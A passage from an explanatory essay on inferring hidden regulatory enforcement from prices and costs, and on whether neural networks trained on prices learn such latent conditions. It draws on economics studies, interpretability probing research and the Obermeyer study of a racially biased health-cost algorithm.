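Hille concludes that German chemical firms faced a fairly strict climate policy throughout, while German metal firms had slightly favourable treatment until 1997 and a strict policy afterwards. By the same measure, Korean policy became less strict, but because the wedges are relative, they can't show whether Korea relaxed its policy or other countries tightened theirs. The fall of the won in 2008 may also have contributed, since it lowered Korean wages in dollars and so made the wage savings from using more energy look smaller.

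One advantage of the method is that it reflects enforcement. A rule that everyone ignores doesn't change how much energy anyone uses, so it produces no wedge. The working paper *Estimating Shadow Prices of Pollution in Selected OECD Countries* suggests shadow prices as an indicator of both regulation and compliance. For the same reason, the absence of a wedge doesn't show whether a rule is missing or just unenforced.

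Causes unrelated to pollution policy can also produce a wedge between shadow and market prices. A foundry with frequent power cuts can't buy all the electricity it wants at the listed price, and one with old machines can't quickly replace workers with energy. Morrison Paul and MacDonald found wedges in American food processing for capital and farm goods, but not for energy. Hille acknowledges that his results depend on the cost formula he chose and on data from firms still in business. Such data could hide the strictest rules if those rules closed the firms that found them most expensive.

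A simpler measure may sometimes be enough. Sato and colleagues (2015) found that in 2010 the average industrial energy price in the most expensive tenth of countries was 2.4 times that in the cheapest tenth. Most of the variation between countries came from taxes, and very little from wholesale prices. They concluded that energy prices are a good proxy for the strictness of emissions policy. A tax enters the price fairly directly, but they could draw this conclusion only because they knew which part of the price was tax.

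### The price of a ton of pollution

In parts of the United States that violate national air-quality standards, the Clean Air Act requires a large new plant to offset its emissions by paying an existing plant in the same area to permanently cut its emissions. The existing plant can do this by installing cleaner equipment than the law requires, producing less or shutting down. Shapiro and Walker (2025), in *Is Air Pollution Regulation Too Lenient?*, used the prices of these offsets to estimate the marginal cost of cutting pollution, meaning the cost of cutting one more ton.

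Suppose an offset costs $3,000 per ton. A new plant could cut its first ton for $500, its second for $2,000 and its third for $6,000. It will cut two tons and buy an offset for the third. Existing plants will cut emissions and sell offsets as long as the price exceeds the cost of cutting another ton. Both sides therefore stop cutting when another ton would cost about as much as an offset, so researchers can estimate the marginal cost from the offset price without studying the plants' equipment. Other pollution rules may raise a plant's costs, but Shapiro and Walker argue that they don't change this choice between cutting emissions and buying offsets.

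The study compared offset prices from 16 states and Washington, DC, for 2010 to 2019 with a model's estimates of the damage, mostly to health, that a ton of pollution does in each county. For nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, cutting a ton brought benefits of $42,000 to $50,000, depending on how the markets were weighted. The average offset price was $1,100 to $4,300, so the benefits were 12 to 37 times the price. For volatile organic compounds (VOCs), another ingredient of smog, they were 9 to 29 times the price. The median ratio across individual markets was 40.

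Shapiro and Walker conclude that regulation in most of these markets is much too lenient. They value a statistical life at $8.8 million, the figure the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prefers. The existing rules on nitrogen oxides would be strict enough only if a life were worth $0.5 million, and those on VOCs only if it were worth $1.1 million.

The ratio of benefits to offset price was below one only in Houston's VOC market, where the benefits of cutting a ton were about half the price of an offset. The price was below $1,000 until 2010, then rose to over $10,000. Cheap gas from fracking had attracted petrochemical plants, and they all needed offsets. Someone who saw only the prices might have concluded that regulation had become stricter.

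The offset price alone also can't show whether regulation is too lenient, because a ton of pollution does more damage in some places than in others. A price of $1,000 would be about equal to the damage from a ton of VOCs in Wyoming, but only a hundredth of the damage from a ton of nitrogen oxides in Los Angeles. In dollars, damage varied more between markets than offset prices did.

Shapiro and Walker checked the prices against other evidence of strictness. Offsets were more expensive where plants reported spending more on pollution control and where they emitted less per dollar of output. Offsets cost about 5.6 times as much in areas rated "extreme", the worst of the five official categories for ozone pollution, as in areas in the mildest category. These checks are reassuring and use data from outside the offset market. By comparison, Shapiro and Walker say that van Soest and colleagues'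 approach needs "strong assumptions".

Offset prices depend on enforcement. Regulators certify each offset, and Shapiro and Walker say the EPA and the states enforce the requirements tightly. If nobody checked, new plants would have little reason to buy offsets, and the price could fall towards zero even if cutting pollution were expensive. The method can therefore measure how lenient a rule is where firms obey it, but it would be unreliable in a country with weak enforcement.

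### Differences between factories

*Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2008) estimates how much output the two countries lose because some factories have too much capital and labour and others have too little. It does not start from a particular law or polluting input. TFP, or total factor productivity, is the output an economy gets from a given amount of capital and labour.

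The method relies on the difference between physical productivity, which is how much a factory makes from its inputs, and revenue productivity, which is how much money it earns from them. Suppose one shoe factory is better run than another and makes more shoes from the same inputs. With nothing in the way, it will attract more capital and labour and make more shoes, and it will have to lower its price to sell them. In Hsieh and Klenow's model, this continues until both factories earn the same revenue per unit of input. Any remaining difference in revenue productivity is then a sign of a distortion. For factory $i$, revenue productivity is proportional to

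$$\frac{(1+\tau_{Ki})^{\alpha}}{1-\tau_{Yi}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of capital in production. The term $\tau_{Yi}$ represents anything that acts like a tax on the factory's output, and $\tau_{Ki}$ represents anything that makes capital more expensive for it relative to labour. Either can be negative, as when a state bank offers a favoured firm cheap loans.

Suppose one shoe factory pays a pollution fee equal to 10% of its sales, and an otherwise identical factory evades it. The factory that pays will have revenue productivity $1/0.9$, or about 1.11, times that of the factory that evades, because the fee keeps it smaller than it would otherwise be. But a factory in a remote town that spends 10% of its sales on transport would have the same revenue productivity as the one that pays the fee.

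The two factories have equal revenue productivities whether both pay the fee or both evade it. The method can therefore detect uneven enforcement within an industry, but it can't distinguish a country where nobody enforces a rule from one where everyone obeys it.

Hsieh and Klenow had accounts for around 40,000 Indian plants a year from 1987 to 1994, and for 100,000 to just over 200,000 Chinese firms a year from 1998 to 2005. Revenue productivity varied more in both countries than in the United States. They calculated that if capital and labour were distributed as efficiently as in American industry, manufacturing productivity would rise by 30% to 50% in China and 40% to 60% in India. In a July 2007 draft, they had estimated 25% to 40% for China and 50% to 60% for India. According to Klenow (2022), misallocation may account for roughly half of China's manufacturing productivity gap with the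 United States and a third of India's.

The United States serves as a benchmark because some of the variation comes from things other than distortions, such as errors in the data or the time it takes to expand a factory. Using the benchmark makes a large difference to the estimates. Restuccia and Rogerson (2017), in *The Causes and Costs of Misallocation*, report that removing all the measured variation would raise productivity by 86% to 110% in China, 100% to 128% in India, and 30% to 43% in the United States. The US figure means that either American industry is badly distorted or the method counts things that aren't distortions.

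### When the model is wrong

Haltiwanger, Kulick and Syverson (2018), in *Misallocation Measures*, argue that the method's interpretation of revenue productivity is correct in only one theoretical case, with strict assumptions about demand and production. If these assumptions don't hold exactly, a measured distortion may not be a sign of inefficiency. For example, Hsieh and Klenow assume that every firm in an industry adds the same percentage to its costs when it sets a price. Suppose most shoe factories add 20%, but one makes a fashionable boot and can add 33%. Its revenue productivity will be about 1.11 times that of the others, the same as if it paid the 10% pollution fee, but the difference comes from its customers' tastes, not from any policy.

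Haltiwanger and colleagues allowed for more general kinds of demand and production and found that much of the variation in revenue productivity reflected shifts in demand, either directly or through distortions that moved with demand. *Returns to Scale, Productivity Measurement* (2021) describes a related problem in American data, where ignoring differences in markups and returns to scale confuses productivity with distortion.

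Economists have answered some other criticisms of the method fairly well. Restuccia and Rogerson report that a 2017 draft by Bils, Klenow and Ruane corrected for measurement error using repeated observations of the same plants. The errors explained a substantial part of the variation, but India's potential gain relative to the United States was still 40% to 60%. Asker and colleagues had argued that the variation could be efficient if firms adjust their capital slowly and business conditions are less stable in poorer countries. David and Venkateswaran tested this by following Chinese firms over time and concluded that slow adjustment explained only a minor share of the variation.

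These answers don't deal with shifts in demand. Comparing India with the United States removes that problem only if demand distorts the measure equally in both countries, and nobody has a strong reason to assume it does.

### Starting from a named policy

Restuccia and Rogerson call Hsieh and Klenow's approach indirect because it measures the total effect of distortions without identifying their causes. The direct approach uses a model or a natural experiment to estimate the effect of one policy. A government can use it to predict what would happen if it changed that policy. But the economist has to measure the policy first, which is difficult when, for example, an official quietly exempts a friend's factory. Restuccia and Rogerson say that discretionary favours, such as selective enforcement of taxes and regulations, can cause misallocation but are hard to measure systematically.

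Direct studies have mostly found small effects. Hopenhayn and Rogerson estimated that making firms pay a year's wages to dismiss a worker would lower productivity by about 2%. Leal studied Mexico, where firms can avoid regulation by staying small, and estimated that uniform enforcement would raise productivity by slightly more than 4%. Restuccia and Rogerson know of no single factor that explains manufacturing losses as large as those Hsieh and Klenow found, and they think many causes probably contribute a little each. Haltiwanger and colleagues' results suggest another explanation, which is that some of the measured losses did not come from distortions.

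### Deciding what to call regulation

A system trained only on costs could do much of the arithmetic in these studies. Hille's wedges come from data on output, wages, capital, and energy prices and use. Hsieh and Klenow needed little more than each plant's industry, value added, wage bill and capital. A system with the same data might well find the same residuals, the parts of firms' behaviour that a model of costs doesn't explain.

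A system trained only on costs would have no particular reason to attribute the patterns it finds in them to regulation. Hille attributes his residual to climate policy because he knows that burning fuel pollutes and that governments try to limit the pollution. Shapiro and Walker know that offsets exist because a law requires them. A system that had never seen the law would treat an offset as an input that new plants need and old plants can supply, like land. Hsieh and Klenow's residual counts as a distortion only under their theory of how firms compete, and another theory would attribute some of it to demand for fashionable products.

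Economists can also compare a residual with events outside the accounts. In China, measured misallocation fell between 1998 and 2005, as one would expect during the government's market reforms. In India it rose between 1987 and 1994, even though the government was dismantling the "licence raj", its controls on which firms could enter manufacturing. Restuccia and Rogerson find this puzzling, and suggest that the licences may have mattered less than people thought or that the method may not isolate true misallocation. Without information about the reforms, a system with only the plant accounts could detect that revenue productivity had become more uneven, but would have no basis for treating that as unexpected.

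## Whether a model trained on prices represents the hidden conditions behind them

Economists who measure regulation from costs start with a formula, then choose a label for the costs it doesn't explain. A neural network starts with random numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusts to make its predictions more accurate. Nobody gives the network a list of hidden conditions to look for, but it may still learn to track some of them if doing so improves its predictions.

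### Why prediction can require a hidden variable

Suppose half the provinces of a country enforce the fume rule, so a casting costs 112 there, and the other half don't, so it costs 104. If a model has no information about a province, its best prediction of the price is 108, which is always off by 4, so the average squared error is 16. If the model could distinguish the two kinds of province, the error would be zero. Training therefore favours any change in the weights that helps the model distinguish them, even though enforcement is a latent variable, meaning a condition that shapes the data but isn't recorded in them.

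The clues can come from other prices. Suppose that among goods from dirty industries, 60% of quotes are below the national average in lax provinces and 20% are in strict ones. By Bayes' rule, each low quote triples the odds that the province is lax, and each ordinary quote halves them (if the quotes are independent). After three low quotes and an ordinary one, the odds are 13.5 to 1, which is a probability $b$ of about 0.93. The best prediction for the casting is now

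$$112 - 8b \approx 104.6,$$

and the expected squared error is $64\,b(1-b)$, or about 4.1. A model that predicts this well has to calculate something equivalent to $b$ from the quotes.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives the general argument for hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each step. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a system needs only the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, and the probability of each symbol in each state. The probabilities of the hidden states together are called a belief state, and $b$ is a very small example.

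According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), Shai and colleagues showed that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, must represent the probabilities of all possible continuations if it minimizes its prediction error. A partly trained model may not reach that minimum, so the result may not apply to it. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) provides experimental support. Transformers trained on interacting processes formed separate beliefs about each, and when the researchers replaced one belief with another, the predictions changed accordingly.

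### Reading a variable from a network's activations

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple model, often a linear regression, that researchers train to predict some variable from those numbers. To look for enforcement, they could run a network on the price records of 200 provinces, fit the regression to predict inspection rates in 150 of them, and test it on the other 50. Researchers usually score such a probe by $R^2$, the share of the variation in inspection rates that it accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0.

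A probe can score well even on a network that has learned nothing. In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) fed data about places, including noisy coordinates among many random numbers, into a small untrained network. A probe on the network's activations still produced a rough map of the world, because the random weights had scrambled the coordinates without destroying them. A probe's score on a trained network therefore needs to be compared with its score on an untrained one.

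*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes another check, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. If this kind of probe gets 90% of the real labels right and 85% of the random ones, most of its success may come from its flexibility. The review recommends simple probes for this reason, since a complicated one may compute the variable itself instead of reading it from the model.

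Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a network to count black shapes in an image, then copied activations from one image into the network's processing of another image with a different count. In the final layers, probes could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the parts of the image containing shapes, yet copying those activations did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, copying could change the answer from 1 to 2 even though the probes did badly, so a poor probe result doesn't show that a variable is unused.

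Language models give a similar result. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models long sequences of unrelated words, generated by a random walk on a hidden grid. The models' activations came to mirror the grid. But when the models had to work out a rule such as "move two steps down" from examples, they reached only about 40% accuracy on the smaller grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so these models could follow the rule but mostly failed to use the grid they had already encoded.

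Researchers can test whether the network uses the information the probe reads by erasing it and seeing whether the predictions get worse. If they do, the network was probably using that information, though the erasure may also have damaged something else. If the predictions don't get worse, the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

### Simulated markets with known traders

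*What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (Acero, 2026) describes the closest experiment to the one we would like. It studies order flow in a financial market, not input costs. The data are messages in which traders place or cancel orders to buy and sell, and they include nothing about factories, materials or regulators.

Nobody knows the process that generates orders in a real market, so a model's hidden states can't be checked against it. Acero therefore built simulated markets in four families and drew new hidden parameters for each run. Each message had four parts: type, price, size and time since the last message. The main models had 14.2 million adjustable weights and were trained only to predict the next part, on 1.6 billion parts per family.

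One family has four types of trader. Momentum traders follow recent price movements, and mean reverters bet against them. A market maker keeps offers to buy and sell open, and noise traders act more or less at random. The mix varies from run to run, and the model's input doesn't show which trader sent each message. In another family, each order makes further orders more likely for a while. Its hidden parameters include how strong this effect is and how fast it fades.

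The table gives the $R^2$ of probes on the trained model after 512 messages. It also gives the scores of two baselines: probes on an untrained network of the same design, and a regression on 22 summary statistics that Acero chose by hand.

| Hidden parameter | Trained model | Untrained network | Summary statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of momentum traders | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Weight of the market maker | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
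| Strength of self-excitation | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Speed at which it fades | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.42 |

The results for momentum trading are better evidence of learning than the 0.97 for market making, though 0.97 is the highest score. Market makers narrow the gap between the best buying and selling prices. That gap averaged 1 tick (the smallest price step) in the third of runs with the most market making and 17.4 ticks in the third with the least, so almost any summary of the messages reveals how much market making there is. Momentum trading leaves a subtler pattern, and the trained model detects it far better than the baseline does. The difference is already large after 32 messages, when the probe scored 0.59 for momentum traders, against a baseline of 0.26.

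Acero accepts that these scores don't show that the model uses the information, and relies on the model's predictions to argue that it does. In the simplest family, we can calculate the best possible prediction from the messages alone. The model's loss came within a thousandth of a nat (a unit of information) of that prediction's loss, which no predictor could achieve without inferring something about the hidden parameters. In the family with four trader types, the model came within 0.011 nats of an ideal predictor that knew the complete state of the simulator. These results are good evidence that the model uses information about the market's hidden condition, but weaker evidence that it uses the particular activations the probe reads, because Acero left altering those activations for later work.

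The most important finding for enforcement is that models trained on more varied markets predict new markets better. Acero held the amount of training data fixed and varied the number of regimes, which are distinct settings of the hidden parameters. This test used the self-exciting markets, not the ones with four trader types. A model trained on one regime had a loss of 3.57 nats on new regimes, when about 1.34 was achievable. Guessing evenly among the possible values of each part of a message would give about 2.43, so the model did worse than guessing, because it confidently applied the patterns of one market to others. The loss fell as the number of regimes rose, and reached 1.34 at 256 regimes.

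With 16 regimes or fewer, the probes also estimated the strength of self-excitation no better from the trained model than from an untrained one. Model size mattered much less than the variety of regimes, since a model with about 150,000 parameters came close to the best achievable loss.

Acero also tested the models on one day of real Nasdaq messages for five shares, from June 2012. Their performance depended on what the simulations had covered. Adding a family of simulations with occasional very large orders and changing activity cut the loss on order sizes from 1.60 to 0.91. The trader probe also produced readings for the real market that varied over the day, but nobody knows the true mix of traders. Acero calls these readings an interpretation, not a validated measurement. A probe trained on a simulated economy would likewise produce an enforcement score for any real country, whether or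 not the score reflected actual enforcement.

### A city inferred from scattered distances

An earlier experiment showed that a language model can infer a hidden fact from training data and name it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements giving the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away. They added noise to the distances, and no single statement identified a city.

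The models correctly named the city behind a code name 56% of the time on average, and chose the right local food 57% of the time when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. They did both without writing out any reasoning. An untrained model, also answering without written reasoning, essentially failed to identify the cities when given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt.

Another of their tasks resembles weak enforcement more closely, because the signal is faint and random. They trained models on single coin flips and tested whether the models could distinguish a coin with a 70% chance of heads from one with an 80% chance. Distinguishing them with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' answers were not very accurate, but those trained on the 80% coin gave more weight to the answer 80%. Using this difference, the researchers could correctly classify 22 of the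 24 GPT-3.5 models.

The failures were substantial. The models could often define a simple function like $x + 14$ after seeing only inputs and outputs, but they struggled with functions that both multiplied and added. In one task, the data came from a mixture of two functions, neither of which had a code name. The models learned to produce the right outputs almost perfectly, but when asked to pick out the functions, they did poorly, though better than the baseline. Results also varied a lot between training runs and with the wording of the question. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of the time would make such inferences in situations that mattered for safety.

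Those models are now old, and even then GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Evans (2026), in the reading list *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, highlights as a notable update Greenblatt's 2025 finding that newer models combined two or three facts without writing out the steps. Evans also describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to make risky financial choices, using data that never mentioned risk. The model then described itself as risk-loving.

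In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied what such training changes inside a model. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, the training often amounted to adding nearly the same set of numbers to the activations for every input. They suggest that the model already represents concepts such as caution or London, and that the extra training pushes it towards the relevant one. When the model was trained to choose safe options, the words closest to the added numbers included "cautious" and "lowering".

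The evidence for cities is less clear. The learned numbers bore little resemblance to the difference between the model's activations for the code name and for the real name, and they varied between training runs. When Wang and colleagues adjusted all the layers instead of one, the model also lost almost all of its ability to identify cities and functions.

If their explanation is broadly right, a system trained only on costs could do only part of what GPT-3.5 did. GPT-3.5 had been trained on text about Paris long before it was trained on distances to City 50337. A system never trained on text about inspectors might combine thousands of weak clues about them in the same way, but it would have no existing concept of an inspector to connect those clues to.

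### Where enforcement would leave a trace

Nobody appears to have published a direct test on procurement or input-cost data, so any conclusion about enforcement has to come by analogy.

A model is more likely to represent a hidden condition if the condition affects many prices and varies across many places and dates. For example, 40 provinces might each have their own labour inspectorate, with inspection campaigns starting and stopping at different times over ten years. During a campaign, employers pay the overtime they owe, so gloves, shirts and castings from that province all get more expensive, roughly in proportion to the labour in them. A model that has seen glove and shirt prices rise can then better predict the price of castings, so training favours tracking whatever the three prices have in common.

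Movements shared by many prices are easy to find. Altmeyer and colleagues applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the patterns that explain most of the variation in a table, to the yields of US government bonds of different maturities. The first pattern closely followed the average level of yields, and the second followed the difference between long-term and short-term yields. The analysis used no information about central banks or recessions. A large neural network should easily find movements that strong.

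Many prices together can also reveal an effect that is too weak to detect in one. Suppose lax enforcement lowers every price by 1, and each price varies with a standard deviation of 5 for other reasons. A single price is then very weak evidence about enforcement. If the other causes affect each price independently, the average of 400 prices has a standard deviation of 0.25, so a difference of 1 is four standard deviations. In practice, fuel costs and exchange rates move many prices at once, so a real table would be much less informative.

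Even when the signal is clear, knowing which provinces are lax can improve the model's price predictions only slightly. If half the provinces are lax, this knowledge reduces the average squared error on each price from 25.25 to 25, or about 1%. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, networks tend to learn simple statistical patterns before complex ones, and in some well-studied cases they learn the strongest correlations first. The model would probably learn about fuel and exchange rates well before it learned about inspectors, and training might stop in between.

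Constant enforcement is the clearest unfavourable case. If no inspector visits any foundry in the dataset, every quote is low by a similar amount, and the model learns a lower average price without needing to infer anything about enforcement. Acero's model with one regime was in much the same position, and its error would have appeared only when it was tested on a different market.

If strictness differs between countries but never changes within them, the model could make good predictions by storing one number for each country. But that number would combine enforcement with wages, power prices and everything else that stays constant there. Changes over time help separate enforcement from the rest, because most of those things don't change on the day an inspection campaign begins. Two causes may still produce the same movement, as with the new inspectorate and the higher minimum wage.

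A model trained on prices is unlikely to represent a breach that leaves one price slightly low, as the use of CFC-11 may have done for foam panels. Tracking the breach would improve its predictions very little, and the effect would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary discount. The same applies where the saving never reaches the buyer, as with the small foundries that charged the full lawful price.

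The model could learn to distinguish degrees of lax enforcement, but not adequate enforcement from strict enforcement, because prices stop responding to tighter enforcement once every foundry complies.

The figure of 256 regimes shouldn't be taken as a target, because it comes from one family of simulated markets with a handful of hidden parameters. Each run also supplied 16,384 messages generated under exactly the rules Acero had set. Forty provinces over ten years make 400 province-years, but enforcement in a province usually changes little from one year to the next, so there may be only a few dozen distinct conditions among them.

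### A pattern without a name

Suppose a model does contain a number that rises when inspectors stay away. One objection is that this number is only an unnamed pattern, because the model does not represent it as being about law or people and would process it no differently from a number that tracked rainfall.

Mathematical work on hidden regimes supports the objection. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of time series, the data determine how many hidden regimes there are and how the series behaves in each, but only up to relabelling. Swapping the names of regime 1 and regime 2 changes no prediction, so even a perfect learner with unlimited data couldn't tell which was "lax". The proof also relies on assumptions about the noise and the form of the model. Without such assumptions,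 contradictory accounts of the regimes can fit the data equally well.

The usual reply is that a few labelled examples are enough to identify what a model's internal representations stand for. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, to estimate statistics about places and companies. Some were obscure, such as the share of mortgages in an American county that were at least 90 days late. With only 50 labelled examples, the probes were more accurate than the model's written answers on nearly every variable. Someone with inspection records for 50 provinces might be able to train a similar probe on a system trained only on costs, then use it to estimate enforcement in the other provinces.

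However, Llama was trained on an enormous amount of text about those places. Buckmann and colleagues also tried to do without labels for the variable they wanted by training on other variables in the same dataset. This usually did worse than the written answers. It worked when they used the written answers as rough labels, but a system trained only on costs doesn't produce written answers.

Labels also can't help a probe distinguish causes that affect prices in the same way. Suppose the system represents cheap labour as a single quantity, whether wages are lawfully low or withheld. If, among the 50 labelled provinces, those with the most wage theft are also the poorest, a probe for wage theft will score well on similar provinces while measuring only cheap labour. It will then wrongly indicate wage theft in a poor province where employers are honest. A researcher could include poor provinces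 with good inspectors among the 50. The probe's score would then drop, which would reveal the problem but not fix it.

A probe also gives the name to the researcher and leaves the system as it was. For the system itself to connect its pattern with law, it would need some text. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that language models can use facts from earlier training data to make inferences about examples of behaviour that they meet later. A cost-trained system would meet the two in the opposite order, and would have to learn to read first. (Nor would having the word give it a correct account of the cause: the model in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) predicted the paths of planets very well while implying a nonsensical law of gravity.)

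A system that can also read may need very little text to work out what its internal numbers represent. If its number for a province jumped in March 2019, along with the prices of gloves, shirts and castings, a single news item reporting that labour inspectors started monthly visits there that month would be a strong hint. A second match, in a different province and month, would make coincidence hard to believe.

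## Exploiting a low price versus modelling the failure behind it

A buyer that knows why foundry C's castings are cheap will place the same orders as a buyer that doesn't, until inspectors arrive at the foundry.

Suppose C fixes its quote for three months at a time, and monthly inspections begin in January. The inspections appear in the buyers' data only as an unlabelled column of numbers. C now has to run its filters and pay for overtime, but its quote stays at 104 until April, when it rises to 112. One system keeps ordering from C until April and then looks elsewhere. It is exploiting a correlation, which means choosing what is cheap without representing why it is cheap.

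In January, the other system predicts the April rise. It might order extra castings while C still charges 104, or reserve capacity at foundry B, whose cheap hydropower doesn't depend on inspectors. It might also look for another region where that column is close to zero. This system has modelled the failure, because part of it tracks enforcement and predicts what happens when enforcement changes.

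If each buyer needs 1,000 castings a month and B is fully booked by April, the first system pays 24,000 more than the second between April and June. Their orders from earlier years might be identical, so an auditor with only those records couldn't tell the systems apart.

The distinction isn't sharp. Suppose twenty other regions have had crackdowns, and the price of castings there rose by about 8 each time. A simple regression on the visits column would then correctly predict the rise at C. But it might also predict a rise at foundry A, which already obeys the rules, and a second rise at C if the inspectors doubled their visits. How well a system models the failure therefore depends partly on how many kinds of change it predicts correctly.

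A system can also model the failure and still behave like the first buyer. If its objective counts only the cost of today's order, C remains as good a choice as B until C's quote changes, whatever the system predicts for April. Orders that anticipate a crackdown are therefore good evidence that the system models the failure, but their absence is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

### A health algorithm trained to predict costs

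The clearest case of exploitation by a deployed system comes from American health care, where the misleading number was spending on patients rather than an input price. Hospitals and insurers use prediction programs to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

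The program predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year using data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs. Its developers had deliberately left out race. The hospital treated a high prediction as a sign of great need. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for enrolment, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

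The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, including transport, competing demands from work and child care, discrimination, and a lack of trust in doctors. Whichever reasons apply, an accurate forecast of costs will rank a sick Black patient below an equally sick White one. Low spending can mean good health or poor access to care, just as a low quote can mean that a supplier has cheap power or that it isn't running its filters.

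The researchers measured the effect by simulating a fairer ranking, replacing White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new programs on the hospital's own data, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each program placed at or above the 97th percentile.

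| What the program predicts | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share, though it stayed well below the simulation's 46.5%. The inputs already contained enough information to rank patients by illness, but training rewarded the cost program only for predicting costs.

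The researchers examined the program's inputs, outputs and training target but didn't look for an internal representation of unequal access, so the study doesn't establish whether it had one. Accurate cost forecasts may even have required some information about access, since Black patients had lower specialist costs and higher emergency costs. This is a case of exploitation because the program could forecast costs without a model of *why* spending was low.

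Testing whether a program has modelled access to care would require a change in that access. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, and those with Black doctors took up significantly more preventive care. If a hospital matched more Black patients with Black doctors, a program that had modelled access should revise its forecasts for those patients. A program that had learned only which claims histories go with low spending would keep making the same forecasts until it received new data.

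The program's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The maker and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Optum, the company behind the program, nevertheless called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. It said the cost model was only one of many elements in selecting patients, and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. But doctors seem to have made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the program or produce evidence against the study, according to another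 report in the AI Incident Database.

A federal rule in the Federal Register (2024) now bans discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that these include software that assesses patients' health or determines their eligibility for care. Health-care organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025. But the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that a reorganisation and changing priorities at the health department had made its enforcement plans unclear, so the rule may itself be weakly enforced. A federal court has since struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* (2026), but the ban on racial discrimination appears to stand.

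Researchers can now detect this kind of distortion with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method that identified the biased cost target from a sample of 1,024 patients. However, the researchers knew each patient's race and had a direct measure of illness, and a system with only the costs would have neither.

### When good decisions require a causal model

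The health program could rely on a correlation because access to care stayed much the same. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that relying on correlations fails if a system has to make good decisions under enough different changes to its environment.

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a model of what affects what and by how much. An agent is anything that makes decisions in pursuit of an objective, and its regret is how much worse it does than the best possible decision-maker. An intervention is a change that someone imposes from outside, such as sending inspectors to foundry C.

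The proof looks for the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a buyer has to choose a supplier before C sets its final price. Foundry D charges 108 whatever happens. C charges 104 if no inspectors come and $X$ if they do, and we tell the buyer that they will come with probability $p$. C's expected price is $104(1-p) + Xp$, so a buyer that minimizes its expected cost switches to D at

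$$p = \frac{4}{X - 104}.$$

If the buyer switches at $p = 0.5$, we can calculate that $X = 112$ without asking it how inspections affect C's price. The buyer must already have that information in some form to switch at the right point.

We learn less from an imperfect buyer than from a perfect one. If its choices may cost up to 0.4 more than the best ones, it could switch anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, and our estimate of $X$ could be anywhere from 111.3 to 112.9. If its choices may cost up to 4 more, a buyer that always chose C would meet that limit, and we would learn nothing about how inspections affect the price. In the theorem, the error of the recovered model is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to regret when regret is small.

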